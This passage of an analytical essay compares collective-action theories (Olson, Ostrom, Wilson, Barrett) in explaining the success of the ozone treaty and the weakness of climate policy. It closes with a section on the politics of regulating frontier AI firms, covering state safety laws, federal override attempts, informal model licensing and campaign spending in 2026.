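| 2. Local fit | Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Proportional burdens | Those who benefit more contribute more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
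| 3. Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitoring | Somebody checks the resource and what people take from it | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Accountable monitors | The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
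| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested organisation | Small groups belong to larger ones that handle larger problems | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The gap is widest for proportional burdens. In one irrigation system in the Peruvian Andes, for example, each farmer's share of the maintenance work depends on how much land they irrigate. The gap is also wide for accountable monitors. At Jylachitti Forest in Nepal, households paid two guards and supervised them. At Dhulikhel Forest, where local authorities paid the guards and villagers did not supervise them, people were beginning to take too much timber.

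These figures may overstate the effect of the principles. The same author usually described both the rules and the outcome, and may have looked harder for good rules in a thriving community. Outcomes can also influence the rules. A study of 95 Indian forests found guards where the forest was in poor condition, apparently because villagers had hired them in response to the damage.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success, which also required no conflict or distrust among users. Successful communities averaged 8.7 of the 11 parts, unsuccessful ones averaged 4.3, and every community with 10 or 11 succeeded. They conclude that combinations of principles matter and that a single principle explains very little. They also found that clear membership matters more when the resource moves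 around, like tuna, and monitoring matters more when it stays put, like a forest. By that reasoning, membership should matter a great deal for gases that spread around the world. But only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, so these finer conclusions are less certain.

### How Ostrom differs from Olson

Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, argued that laboratory experiments contradict Olson's prediction that self-interested people in large groups will contribute nothing. In a typical experiment, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. With ten players, for example, each $10 contributed might pay $5 to every player. The group receives $50 but the contributor gets back only $5, so a player who cares only about their own money would give nothing. Real players give 40% to 60% of their money in the first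 round. Contributions then fall, and more than 70% of players give nothing in the last round if they know it is the last.

Ostrom explained this pattern by differences in people's motives. Some people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do and stop when they see too much free riding. Others will spend their own money to punish free riders, even in the last round, when they cannot profit from it. Cooperation lasts if conditional cooperators can recognise one another and somebody keeps selfish players in check.

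Communication matters more in Ostrom's theory than in Olson's. In the experiments, talking face to face raised contributions substantially and kept them high until the end, while exchanging promises by computer helped much less. If players cared only about money, talking would have made no difference, because they could break any promise without penalty.

Ostrom's account also makes monitoring easier to explain. A purely selfish person would not help watch the neighbours, since everybody shares the benefit, but communities often take turns as guards or hire one together. The first fine is usually too small to outweigh the gain from cheating. It mainly shows offenders that others have noticed and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying. Weak enforcement from outside can be worse than none. In an experiment in three Colombian villages, an outside rule with imperfect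 enforcement produced less cooperation than letting people talk.

Ostrom treated group size as one of many influences on cooperation, along with leadership, past experience and how much people depend on the resource. People in a large group cannot all talk to or watch one another, but they can form small groups within larger ones. Some farmer-run irrigation systems have five such layers.

The experiments are better evidence against Olson's view of motives than against his claim about large groups. Olson would call ten people who can see one another an intermediate group, and he left open whether such groups succeed. The experiments also tested individuals, while a government's position emerges from ministries, voters and industries that may trust foreigners to very different degrees.

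### Ozone before and after the treaty

Epstein and colleagues used earlier studies of the Montreal Protocol to code the ozone case in two periods, 1977–1988 and 1989–2012. The protocol took effect in 1989.

The starting conditions for cooperation between states on ozone were unpromising. Cuts in America and Europe would achieve little if production moved elsewhere. Some of the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for as long as 550 years, so most negotiators would not live to see the benefits. There were many states, and they differed in whether they produced the chemicals and whether they could afford substitutes. The industry was in a much better position to organise, because it had a few major producers with similar interests and a lot to lose. Conditions that help fishers protect a lake can also help companies resist regulation of their products. Epstein and colleagues conclude that the theory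 would have predicted successful resistance by the industry.

The second period looked very different.

| Condition | 1977–1988 | 1989–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in making the rules | Limited | High |
| Fit between the scale of the rules and the problem | Poor | Good |
| Proportional burdens | Absent | Present |
| Nested organisation | Absent, later informal | Formal |
| Monitoring of countries' behaviour | Limited | Present |
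| Graduated sanctions | Absent | Absent |
| Technological substitute | Absent | Present |
| Economic dependence on the chemicals | High | Low |
| Scientific consensus | Absent | Present |
| Leadership | Present | Present |

Epstein and colleagues also report better scientific knowledge, closer coordination of national rules and a more united campaign by environmental groups. Bargaining became simpler as countries with similar interests formed blocs. UNEP unofficially represented the developing countries.

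Between the periods, 11 of the 13 conditions changed, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Some of the changes resulted partly from the treaty. Countries depended less on CFCs after 1989 because they had agreed to give them up, and most of the patents on substitutes came after the agreement. The coders knew how the case had ended and settled their ratings by discussion, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the ratings are.

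Cooperation on ozone succeeded without the clear boundaries that Ostrom's first principle calls for. No group of countries could keep the ozone layer's benefits to itself, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that this helped by creating a sense of global crisis. That explanation is doubtful, because climate change is just as global and has not had the same effect.

### Proportional burdens and the Multilateral Fund

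Among farmers who share a canal, proportional burdens mean that those who get more water do more of the work. Epstein and colleagues adapt the principle to pollution, so that countries that caused more of the problem do more to solve it. The ozone treaty did this by giving developing countries more time to comply and creating the Multilateral Fund, which paid for technology and helped with the cost of substitutes. The parties made the fund permanent in 1992. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

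The Multilateral Fund helps to explain how the Montreal Protocol grew from a mostly Western treaty into a universal one, but not why countries agreed to it in 1987, before the fund existed. Industrialised countries also had a selfish reason to pay into the fund, since a growing CFC industry in developing countries would have undone their own cuts.

On ozone, the original principle and the adapted one implied that much the same countries should pay, because the industrialised countries had emitted most of the CFCs and were also likely to suffer much of the harm. The two principles conflict on climate. By the estimates that Sunstein used, India stood to lose a far larger share of its output from warming than the United States did. India would also owe the larger share of its income if the countries that benefit most from preventing warming should pay most, but the United States would owe far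 more if payments were based on past emissions. A climate fund therefore has to settle a dispute about fairness that the ozone fund largely avoided.

### Did the ozone treaty lack graduated sanctions?

The treaty's documents cast doubt on the coding of sanctions as absent after 1989. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures* sets out three responses to a country that breaks the rules. The parties can offer help, such as money, technology or training. They can also issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including those that concern trade and funding. UNEP's draft of the list (1991) already had nearly the same wording. Options that UNEP circulated earlier that year included treating a state as a non-party for a fixed period.

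UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure (1998)* explains how a case proceeds. The country in difficulty, another country or the treaty's secretariat can raise it. A committee of ten elected parties then looks into the causes and seeks an "amicable solution". The committee exchanges information with the Multilateral Fund, which can pay for a remedy in a developing country. The country under review may join the discussion but may not help write the recommendation. The full meeting of the parties makes the final decision.

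UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* shows the procedure at work in 2025. Israel reported that it had consumed 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, weighted by ozone damage, against a limit of 1.6, and the committee asked for a plan to correct this. The committee congratulated Libya, which had returned to compliance and banned imports of cooling equipment containing HCFCs. North Korea had exceeded its limits in 2023 and 2024 and had already received a caution. The committee reminded it that the parties might next consider cutting off its supply of HCFCs.

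This sequence closely resembles the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's communities, although it begins with help instead of a small fine. Epstein and colleagues mention that the parties had never used the protocol's sanctions, which implies that sanctions existed. Graduated sanctions would be better coded as existing on paper for 1989–2012. High compliance is then weak evidence for their suggestion that such sanctions matter less among states, because a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, a penalty for outsiders that the coding leaves out.

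The procedure relies heavily on countries to report their own data, so it works better when a government is struggling to comply than when it is hiding emissions. Air measurements can reveal hidden emissions, but the parties have been slow to expand them. A text from their 2025 meeting, in UNEP's records, requests only $100,000 for work on new monitoring sites in 2026, and in November 2025 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for the stations.

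### Climate policy at many levels

Ostrom thought that climate policy should begin before there was a treaty as strong as the one on ozone. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), which followed a 2009 World Bank report on the same subject, she accepted that a global treaty was necessary but argued that doing nothing until governments agreed on one was the riskiest course.

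In a polycentric system, many centres of decision, such as cities, states, countries and international bodies, make their own rules but take account of one another. The idea came from research on American cities, where critics regarded the many separate local authorities as chaotic. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. They never found a large department that provided better direct services to citizens than the smaller ones in the same metropolitan area.

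Olson's logic predicts little action on climate because the benefit of each emissions cut is spread over the whole world. Ostrom pointed out that many cuts also have local benefits. Insulation lowers a family's heating bill, and less traffic means cleaner air for a city. Governments that try different policies can also learn from each other's results, and people in a town or region can more easily trust that others are doing their share.

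Local benefits can justify only some of the necessary emissions cuts. Suppose a city can spend 50 million dollars on a bus network that gives its residents 60 million in cleaner air and quicker journeys, and gives the rest of the world 10 million in reduced warming. The city has reason to build it without any treaty. But it has no reason to spend 50 million on its own on a project worth 20 million to its residents and 100 million to everybody else, even though the world would gain much more from it.

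Ostrom's examples are better evidence of activity than of results. By 2010, 1,026 American mayors had promised to cut emissions by at least 5% from 1990 levels, and ten eastern states had created a carbon market for power plants. Oberlin College reduced electricity use in its dormitories by 32% with feedback, education and incentives, but a short campaign among students is weak evidence about how to change an energy system. Ostrom also credited the European carbon market with substantial cuts, citing a 2% fall in carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2005, but the market opened only in 2005, so it cannot explain most of that fall.

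Later events give the approach some support. Washington State's carbon market survived a repeal vote in 2024, so it was still in place when the federal government repealed most of its own power plant standards. German subsidies helped make solar panels cheap worldwide, which is the kind of learning Ostrom had in mind. Growth in world emissions has also slowed, but the total is still at a record high, and nobody has shown how much of the slowdown is due to local action.

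### Leakage, false credits and free riders

Ostrom discussed the main objections herself. One is leakage, which occurs when a rule in one place moves emissions to another. If a state's limits cut emissions from its cement plants by 10 million tonnes, but plants elsewhere expand and emit 4 million tonnes more, the net reduction is 6 million tonnes. The ozone treaty reduced this problem by including nearly every country and restricting trade with the rest. A city or state acting alone has no comparable remedy. Policies that differ from place to place can also split the market for a new technology into parts too small to justify the investment.

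Carbon credits, which let one polluter pay for cuts by another, create opportunities for cheating. A study of 93 projects in a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol found that in most cases the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge. Almost 30% of the credits in the scheme came from destroying HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that forms when factories make certain refrigerants. Producers could earn nearly twice as much from these credits as from the refrigerants, and some appear to have produced the gas mainly to destroy it. But the scheme was part of a global treaty, so its failures are not evidence against local action in particular.

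Free riding remains the most serious objection. Ostrom conceded that many governments and companies were greatly increasing their emissions without any plan to limit them. She replied that some would also try to free ride under a global treaty. That is true, but a treaty with trade restrictions or other penalties could make free riding more expensive, while voluntary efforts cannot.

### What the theory can predict in advance

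A forecaster using Ostrom's theory in 1986 would probably have been wrong about ozone. Most of her design principles describe arrangements that people create in order to cooperate, so nobody can check for them until cooperation has begun. Before then, a forecaster can use only the starting conditions, which in the ozone case favoured the industry.

The principles are more useful once governments have written an agreement. The Paris Agreement has wide participation and regular reporting, but no common rule limiting each country's emissions and no penalty for missing a target. An observer in 2015 could therefore have expected it to restrain emissions less than the Montreal Protocol restrained CFCs. The observer could not have used the theory to predict how much less, because it does not specify how much each principle matters or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

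The principles also may not apply to states at all. Cox and colleagues studied only communities. They think that proportional burdens, conflict resolution, nesting and participation could plausibly work at a larger scale, but other scholars they cite, such as Fikret Berkes and Oran Young, question whether principles drawn from small communities can be scaled up. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argue that the principles are incomplete, and that Ostrom's successful groups were able to adopt them because they were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". If so, adopting the principles is partly a sign that a group can already cooperate, and copying them may not help a group that cannot. The largest users of CFCs were vulnerable to one another's emissions, but by the estimates Sunstein used, Russia could expect to gain from moderate warming.

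## How well each theory predicts both outcomes

Explaining the two outcomes now is easier than predicting them would have been. A fair test of each theory therefore uses only information that was available in early 1985 for ozone and in December 1997 for climate.

In early 1985 governments had just agreed the Vienna Convention. British scientists did not report the ozone hole until shortly after the convention opened for signature, according to the OECD. The latest American estimates at the time put eventual ozone loss at only 2% to 4%, and DuPont and ICI had stopped work on substitutes. In December 1997 governments had just adopted the Kyoto Protocol, although the US Senate had voted 95–0 that summer against a treaty of that kind. Sunstein notes that George W. Bush later cited the vote when he rejected Kyoto. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that the total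 benefits of the cuts should exceed their costs if countries made the cuts at low cost, but doubted that the treaty would achieve even the cuts it promised.

| Theory | Known in early 1985 | Prediction for ozone | Known in December 1997 | Prediction for climate | Premise added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson, on firms and citizens | A few firms made most CFCs; each citizen had little at stake | Producers block controls | Large fossil fuel companies had much to lose; each citizen had little at stake | Producers block or weaken controls | CFC producers could profit from controls |
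| Olson, on states | The US was a very large user, but its gain from controls was uncertain | Some American cuts, no worldwide ban | There were many large emitters, and none clearly gained by acting alone | Little action | The EPA estimated an enormous American gain |
| Critical mass | The US and a few small northern countries wanted controls; the main European producers did not | A treaty among the keen states only | The EU was keen, the US Senate was hostile and China had no target | Too few big emitters take part | Trade restrictions drew in other states |
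| Wilson | A few firms would pay; the public would benefit but had lost interest | Producers win unless an entrepreneur revives the issue | Energy companies and fuel users would pay; the public would benefit | Opponents usually win | The ozone hole revived the issue, and producers came to expect a profit |
| Sprinz and Vaahtoranta | The US was an intermediate and West Germany a dragger | A compromise with modest cuts | Costs were high, and expected American damage was low | A weak treaty | Falling costs made states more willing to cut |
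| Ostrom | There were many states, slow benefits and little monitoring | Cooperation fails | The same problems affected far more industries | Cooperation fails | Governments built the missing institutions after 1987 |
| **Actual outcome** | | A 50% cut agreed in 1987, then an almost complete phase-out | | Emissions at a record high in 2026 | |

All the theories get climate roughly right, but this is weak evidence for them, because predicting that every ambitious environmental treaty would fail would have worked as well. Ozone is the harder test, and most of them fail it. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme comes closest, because it predicts the compromise that governments began with, but it gives no reason to expect the phase-out that followed. Wilson's prediction is hard to fault only because it allows for a successful entrepreneur without predicting when one will appear.

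Some of the added premises are less arbitrary than others. By the end of 1986, an observer could have known about the ozone hole and DuPont's support for international limits, and revised the forecast before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The institutions relevant to Ostrom's theory came only later.

### Few producers can help or hinder a rule

In *Addressing Global Environmental Externalities*, Libecap (2013) identifies four things that make international agreements costly to reach and enforce: uncertain science, differing preferences, unequal information, and the prospect of cheating or new producers. Having few producers helps with most of these. If every party negotiated separately with every other, five parties would need 10 sets of talks and 190 would need 17,955, though real negotiators reduce the difference by forming blocs. A few large factories are also easier to check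 than millions of chimneys and exhaust pipes. The CFC makers had their own system for reporting production, which DuPont had helped to develop, according to Maxwell and Briscoe.

Being so few also makes it easier for the producers to organise. Suppose again that a rule costs each of five firms 100 million dollars and that an effective campaign costs 20 million. Any one of the firms would pay for a campaign against the rule. If the rule also lets each firm earn 130 million from a substitute, each gains 30 million overall, and any one of them would pay for a campaign in favour. If 500 firms shared the same total gain, each would receive only 300,000 dollars and none would pay for the campaign alone.

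Concentration affects how strongly producers act, while their expected profit or loss decides which side they take. A handful of companies dominated CFC production both in 1980, when DuPont organised resistance to the EPA, and in 1986, when DuPont supported international limits, so the number of producers cannot explain its change of position. A small number of producers predicts a successful rule only if they also have a reason to want it. Oye and Maxwell reached a similar conclusion from several environmental cases, including air quality and groundwater.

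The producers' expectations may be wrong. Kelsey (2014) reports in *The Green Spiral* that by 1992 DuPont, ICI and Atochem had all found demand for HFC-134a growing more slowly than they had hoped. An observer who knew the companies' eventual profits but not their forecasts might therefore have misjudged which side they would take.

Producers may also gain a reason to support regulation only after it begins. In what Kelsey calls a green spiral, a weak first rule leads companies to build factories for cleaner products. They then want a stricter rule to protect that investment, which makes the next negotiation easier. In 1992, a DuPont official said that a faster CFC phase-out would increase demand for its substitute.

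Kelsey argues that Kyoto was too weak to start a green spiral in the United States and China. Cheap measures such as improving efficiency can reduce emissions without giving any industry a large new investment to defend. Denmark and California developed their own green spirals, which helps explain why they adopted strict rules without a strong treaty.

This account is better at explaining why the ozone treaty grew stricter than why governments signed it, because most of the investment came after 1987. To explain the signing, Kelsey relies partly on the American spray-can ban and the strength of green politics in West Germany. Investment also doesn't guarantee that rules will last, as American wind and solar companies found in 2025.

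### Substitutes, science and a vivid harm

A substitute changes the politics most when the regulated companies can sell it themselves. CFC makers already knew much of the necessary chemistry, and their customers could keep buying refrigerants from them. Coal companies have no such advantage in making solar panels. Cheap solar power reduces the national cost of cutting emissions, but it may increase a coal company's losses and give it more reason to fight regulation. Some power companies are better placed because they can replace a coal plant with a wind farm.

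Having a substitute is also not enough, since CFC makers shelved theirs when the threat of regulation faded. Kelsey makes the same point about low-carbon technologies, which existed for most industries by 2014 but usually cost more than fossil fuels. Some have since become much cheaper, but much of the fossil fuel industry still has reason to resist.

Agreed science was neither necessary for the first ozone cuts nor sufficient for deep cuts in carbon dioxide. Governments signed the ozone treaty a year before an international panel confirmed, in 1988, that ozone was declining worldwide. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says that even this panel did not provide a consensus on the causes, and disputes the many official accounts that credit the treaty to scientists who spoke with one voice. Climate scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide continuously since 1958 and had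 a UN assessment body from 1988, yet governments did much less about climate change. Agreed science may still have mattered for the later ozone rules, since DuPont announced its phase-out soon after the 1988 report.

The ozone hole may have done more than scientific agreement to get the negotiations moving. Before its discovery, people imagined the ozone layer slowly wearing thin. The hole was a single, alarming image, and it surprised scientists. Climate change has many images, such as floods and stranded polar bears, but Grundmann points out that none is unexpected. Legal Planet doubts that the harm from ozone loss was more immediate than the harm from climate change, because most of the cancers were also in the future. It suggests that cancer felt more real, since nearly everyone in a rich country knew somebody who had died of it.

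The discovery of the ozone hole explains the timing better than it explains who changed sides. The British and French governments learned about the hole at the same time as the American government, and both still resisted controls in 1987.

Grundmann's own explanation is that ozone loss was a "tame" problem and climate change is a "wicked" one. A tame problem has an identifiable solution, so people can tell when they have solved it. For ozone, the solution was to stop making the chemicals. People can only manage a wicked problem, and they disagree about what would count as success. Grundmann lists 12 proposed responses to climate change, from nuclear power to abolishing capitalism, and notes that many of them conflict.

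The distinction is useful but partly a product of hindsight, because a problem can look tame once people have found a working solution. In 1985 governments disagreed about whether to restrict spray cans or total production, and nobody was sure that substitutes would be safe. Grundmann also suggests splitting climate change into smaller problems, such as cement or steel, each with its own measure of success.

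### Trade restrictions and treaty design

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, accepts that ozone was an unusually favourable case but thinks the treaty itself also made a huge difference. The treaty limited each country's production of CFCs and also its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its own factories and importing the same chemicals. The treaty's cuts were permanent, while Kyoto's first targets covered only five years of the 40 or 50 that a coal plant may run. The ozone treaty also required cuts from every member, rich or poor.

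Barrett considers the trade restrictions the main incentive to join and comply. Members were to ban trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how this could create a tipping point, because the market open to outsiders shrank whenever another country joined. Suppose a country saves 50 million dollars by staying out but loses 2 million in trade for each member. It comes out 10 million ahead if the treaty has 20 members, but 10 million behind if it has 30. Once enough countries have joined, joining can therefore become worthwhile for all the others, even those that care little about ozone.

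The threat of a ban could work only if others believed that members would impose it. Members had reason to do so, because the ban would stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett reports that they never needed to impose it.

If an environmental treaty isn't linked to trade or some other issue, its members can punish a free rider only by polluting more themselves, which harms them too. *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation* (Neumayer, 2001) explains that economic models therefore predict such treaties will either attract few members or require little of them. The problem matters less when emission cuts are cheap and valuable, as they were for ozone, because countries have good reason to act anyway. It matters most when cuts are valuable but expensive, as Neumayer judged them to be for climate. This reasoning fits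 both outcomes, but Neumayer wrote after governments had made the main decisions on ozone.

Kyoto's penalty shows why punishment is weak without such a link. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to take part in that period, or demand a generous new limit before agreeing to join. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its Kyoto target, and the government had given up on meeting the target.

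Kelsey objects that trade restrictions are partly a result of political will. Climate negotiators knew about them but did not adopt them, which leaves unexplained why governments wanted them for ozone and not for climate. The objection is a good one, but practical difficulties also matter. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but they cannot tell by inspecting a steel beam how much carbon dioxide its maker emitted, and identical beams from the same country may differ greatly. Even the ozone treaty's members dropped a plan to restrict goods made using CFCs but not containing them, after experts found it impracticable. A broad climate treaty would need that kind of restriction, based on how goods are made.

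The effect of a threat that nobody carried out is also hard to measure. Some countries may have joined the ozone treaty for the funding it offered or because they wanted to protect the ozone layer. Comparing more treaties might help. The treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members, but in different ways (Shepherd 2014, *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*).

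### What two cases can show

Ozone and climate differ in at least eight ways that could explain their outcomes: the number of producers, the range of industries, the cost of substitutes, who sells those substitutes, the size of the national gain, the overlap between polluters and victims, whether the harm was discovered suddenly, and trade restrictions. Any one of these eight differences, or any combination of them, fits the record, which makes 255 possible explanations for a single contrast. The cases are also not independent, because climate negotiators copied parts of the ozone treaty.

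Kelsey narrows the list by coding 19 possible causes for both ozone and climate. Fifteen get the same code in both cases, including "concentrated costs, diffuse benefits", so Wilson's entrepreneurial type does not by itself distinguish the two. The four that differ are the scope of the problem, the two entries for trade restrictions and the voting rules, though the voting rules differ less clearly.

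A cause that is present in both cases may still matter in combination with another. Coding each cause as simply present or absent also leaves out differences of degree. Costs were concentrated in both cases, but CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while many fossil fuel companies sell little besides fossil fuels.

Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence when they hold more of these causes constant. Epstein and colleagues' before-and-after coding of ozone could not do this. Between 1987 and 1990, Britain and France faced the same treaty and the same science, and each had one major CFC producer. Britain's ICI asked for stricter international controls in November 1988 and was building an HFC-134a plant costing about £30 million. France's Atochem was still at the pilot and planning stage. By the London negotiations of June 1990, Britain had switched from opposing stricter rules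 to supporting them, while France still resisted. By 1992, Atochem had also invested in substitutes, and France was no longer a major opponent of CFC controls.

Kelsey cites the political scientist Markus Jachtenfuchs, who wrote in 1990 that the British government softened its position only after ICI had dropped its total opposition. The change is often attributed to new evidence of ozone loss, but France had that evidence too. West Germany is the exception, because its government pressed for deep cuts while its main producer, Hoechst, was still lobbying for weak ones. A government can therefore act without its industry's support if public demand is strong enough.

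The same treaty covered CFCs and methyl bromide, but its controls were weaker on methyl bromide, whose makers had no substitute to sell. This suggests that good treaty design is not enough to produce strong controls. Britain and the United States reversed positions between ozone and climate, but this is weaker evidence because many things could have caused the reversal.

In 2008 Barrett suggested that governments could control HFCs better under a separate agreement like the ozone treaty than under Kyoto, which combined them with carbon dioxide. Governments later did this through the Kigali Amendment, and world HFC use has begun to fall. Cutting HFCs has as diffuse a benefit as cutting carbon dioxide, so a diffuse climate benefit does not by itself prevent an effective treaty. But it is unclear how much of this success came from treaty design, because a few chemical companies again had newer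 refrigerants to sell.

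## Who organises for and against regulating frontier AI firms

Frontier AI, like the CFC business, has few producers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count between five and ten firms in the United States, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop. Any of these firms could afford to fight a rule alone. Whether a firm would want to fight depends on the rule, and the main proposals fall into different types in Wilson's scheme.

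| Kind of rule | Who pays | Who gains, or hopes to | Closest type | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties on the largest developers | A few AI firms | The public | Entrepreneurial | Firms win unless an entrepreneur rouses voters | One veto, then two mild state laws |
| Federal override of state AI laws | People whom state laws protect | AI firms and their investors | Client | Quiet success | The Senate rejected it 99–1 in 2025 |
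| Licensing of new models | New entrants and customers | Established AI firms | Client | Established firms ask for it | Informal licensing hit established firms first |
| Rules that protect other groups from AI firms | AI firms | Professions, unions, neighbours of data centres | Interest-group | A long conflict with no final winner | Local voters mostly sided against data centres |

### Safety duties in California and New York

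California's 2024 bill SB 1047 is a clear case of entrepreneurial politics. It would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If they failed and disaster followed, the state attorney general could have sued them.

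State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, acted as its policy entrepreneur. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The opposing firms won, as Wilson's scheme would predict, but only after most legislators had voted against them.

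A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It imposes no general duty of care and caps fines at $1 million per violation. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating its maximum fines down from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

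Wilson thought entrepreneurial politics could produce unusually strict laws, but these two laws are milder than a compromise might have been. OpenAI and Anthropic are now each worth close to a trillion dollars, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), so a $1 million fine is about a millionth of either company's value. The laws may have passed partly because they cost the firms too little to be worth a hard fight.

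### Override and licensing

A federal override of state AI laws looks like client politics, since it would spare a few firms from following many sets of rules while slightly weakening everybody else's protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to add an override to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

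The classification was wrong about who would lose. A federal override of state AI laws takes authority away from governors, state legislators and state attorneys general, who are already organised and have members of both parties in Congress to speak for them. Because both the winners and the losers are organised, this is interest-group politics, in which Wilson expected laws to resemble contracts.

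Recent proposals do look more like contracts, because they offer federal safety rules in exchange for an override. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, contains an override clause. So did a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said that the override clause was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

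Capture theory's boldest prediction is that established firms will want licensing. Suppose a licence costs 20 million dollars in testing and legal work. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with revenue of 10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with 40 million. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues similarly that rules written for a particular technology tend to favour the companies that already dominate it, and would prefer to leave AI to general law on matters such as fraud and negligence.

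OpenAI's record fits the prediction at first and then departs from it. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. By August 2025 the company's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against strict regulation. Licensing can keep out competitors, but it also puts licensed firms at risk, because the agency can refuse their next licence.

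The informal American licensing of 2026 showed how large that risk is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed creating a licence, but the government still intervened with two of the established firms that licensing is supposed to protect. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

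Client politics could still develop inside such a system. Each approval is worth a great deal to one company, while any extra danger is spread over everyone, as with the exemptions that let American growers keep using methyl bromide. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with officials who have wide discretion. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, predicts that the new Congress will examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom.

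Safety duties like those in SB 1047 would give established firms much less protection than a licence, because they exempt companies that have not trained a very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a threshold based on training is a poor way to decide which companies to cover. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computing power on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies by their yearly spending on AI research or computing. That would also exempt start-ups, and it would keep the cost on a few firms that know they will pay it.

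### AI firms against other organised groups

Some rules set AI firms against equally well-organised groups. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay by Dean Ball, describes a hypothetical agency created to prevent AI catastrophes. No catastrophe occurs, but parents begin to educate their children with AI and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions press legislators to act. The agency needs to keep its staff busy and defend its budget, so it finds reasons to investigate the models these parents use. Ball used teachers as an example and expected doctors and lawyers to behave similarly.

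Teachers' unions have since entered AI politics, but through ordinary electoral politics. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns against politicians whom the AI industry supports. No agency has yet bent a catastrophe law to protect teachers, so Ball's mechanism, though plausible, remains hypothetical.

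The neighbours of data centres have been more successful. A data centre can raise electricity prices and use scarce water locally, so its costs are concentrated, while the wider public hardly notices any one building. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40, by Gage's count. This fits Olson's theory well, since people who would not join a campaign about the distant risks of AI will turn out to oppose a data centre near their homes.

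### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Frontier AI firms have ample reason to spend money on politics. A rule that reduced the value of a trillion-dollar company by 0.1% would cost its owners 1 billion dollars. Campaign Legal Center counts more than 180 million dollars in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, and describes the donors as a small group working to impose their preferences on everyone else. However, the total includes gifts from donors who were trying to defeat one another.

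Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Network | Main backers | Aim | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides the states | Won safe seats, lost its competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier AI firms | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
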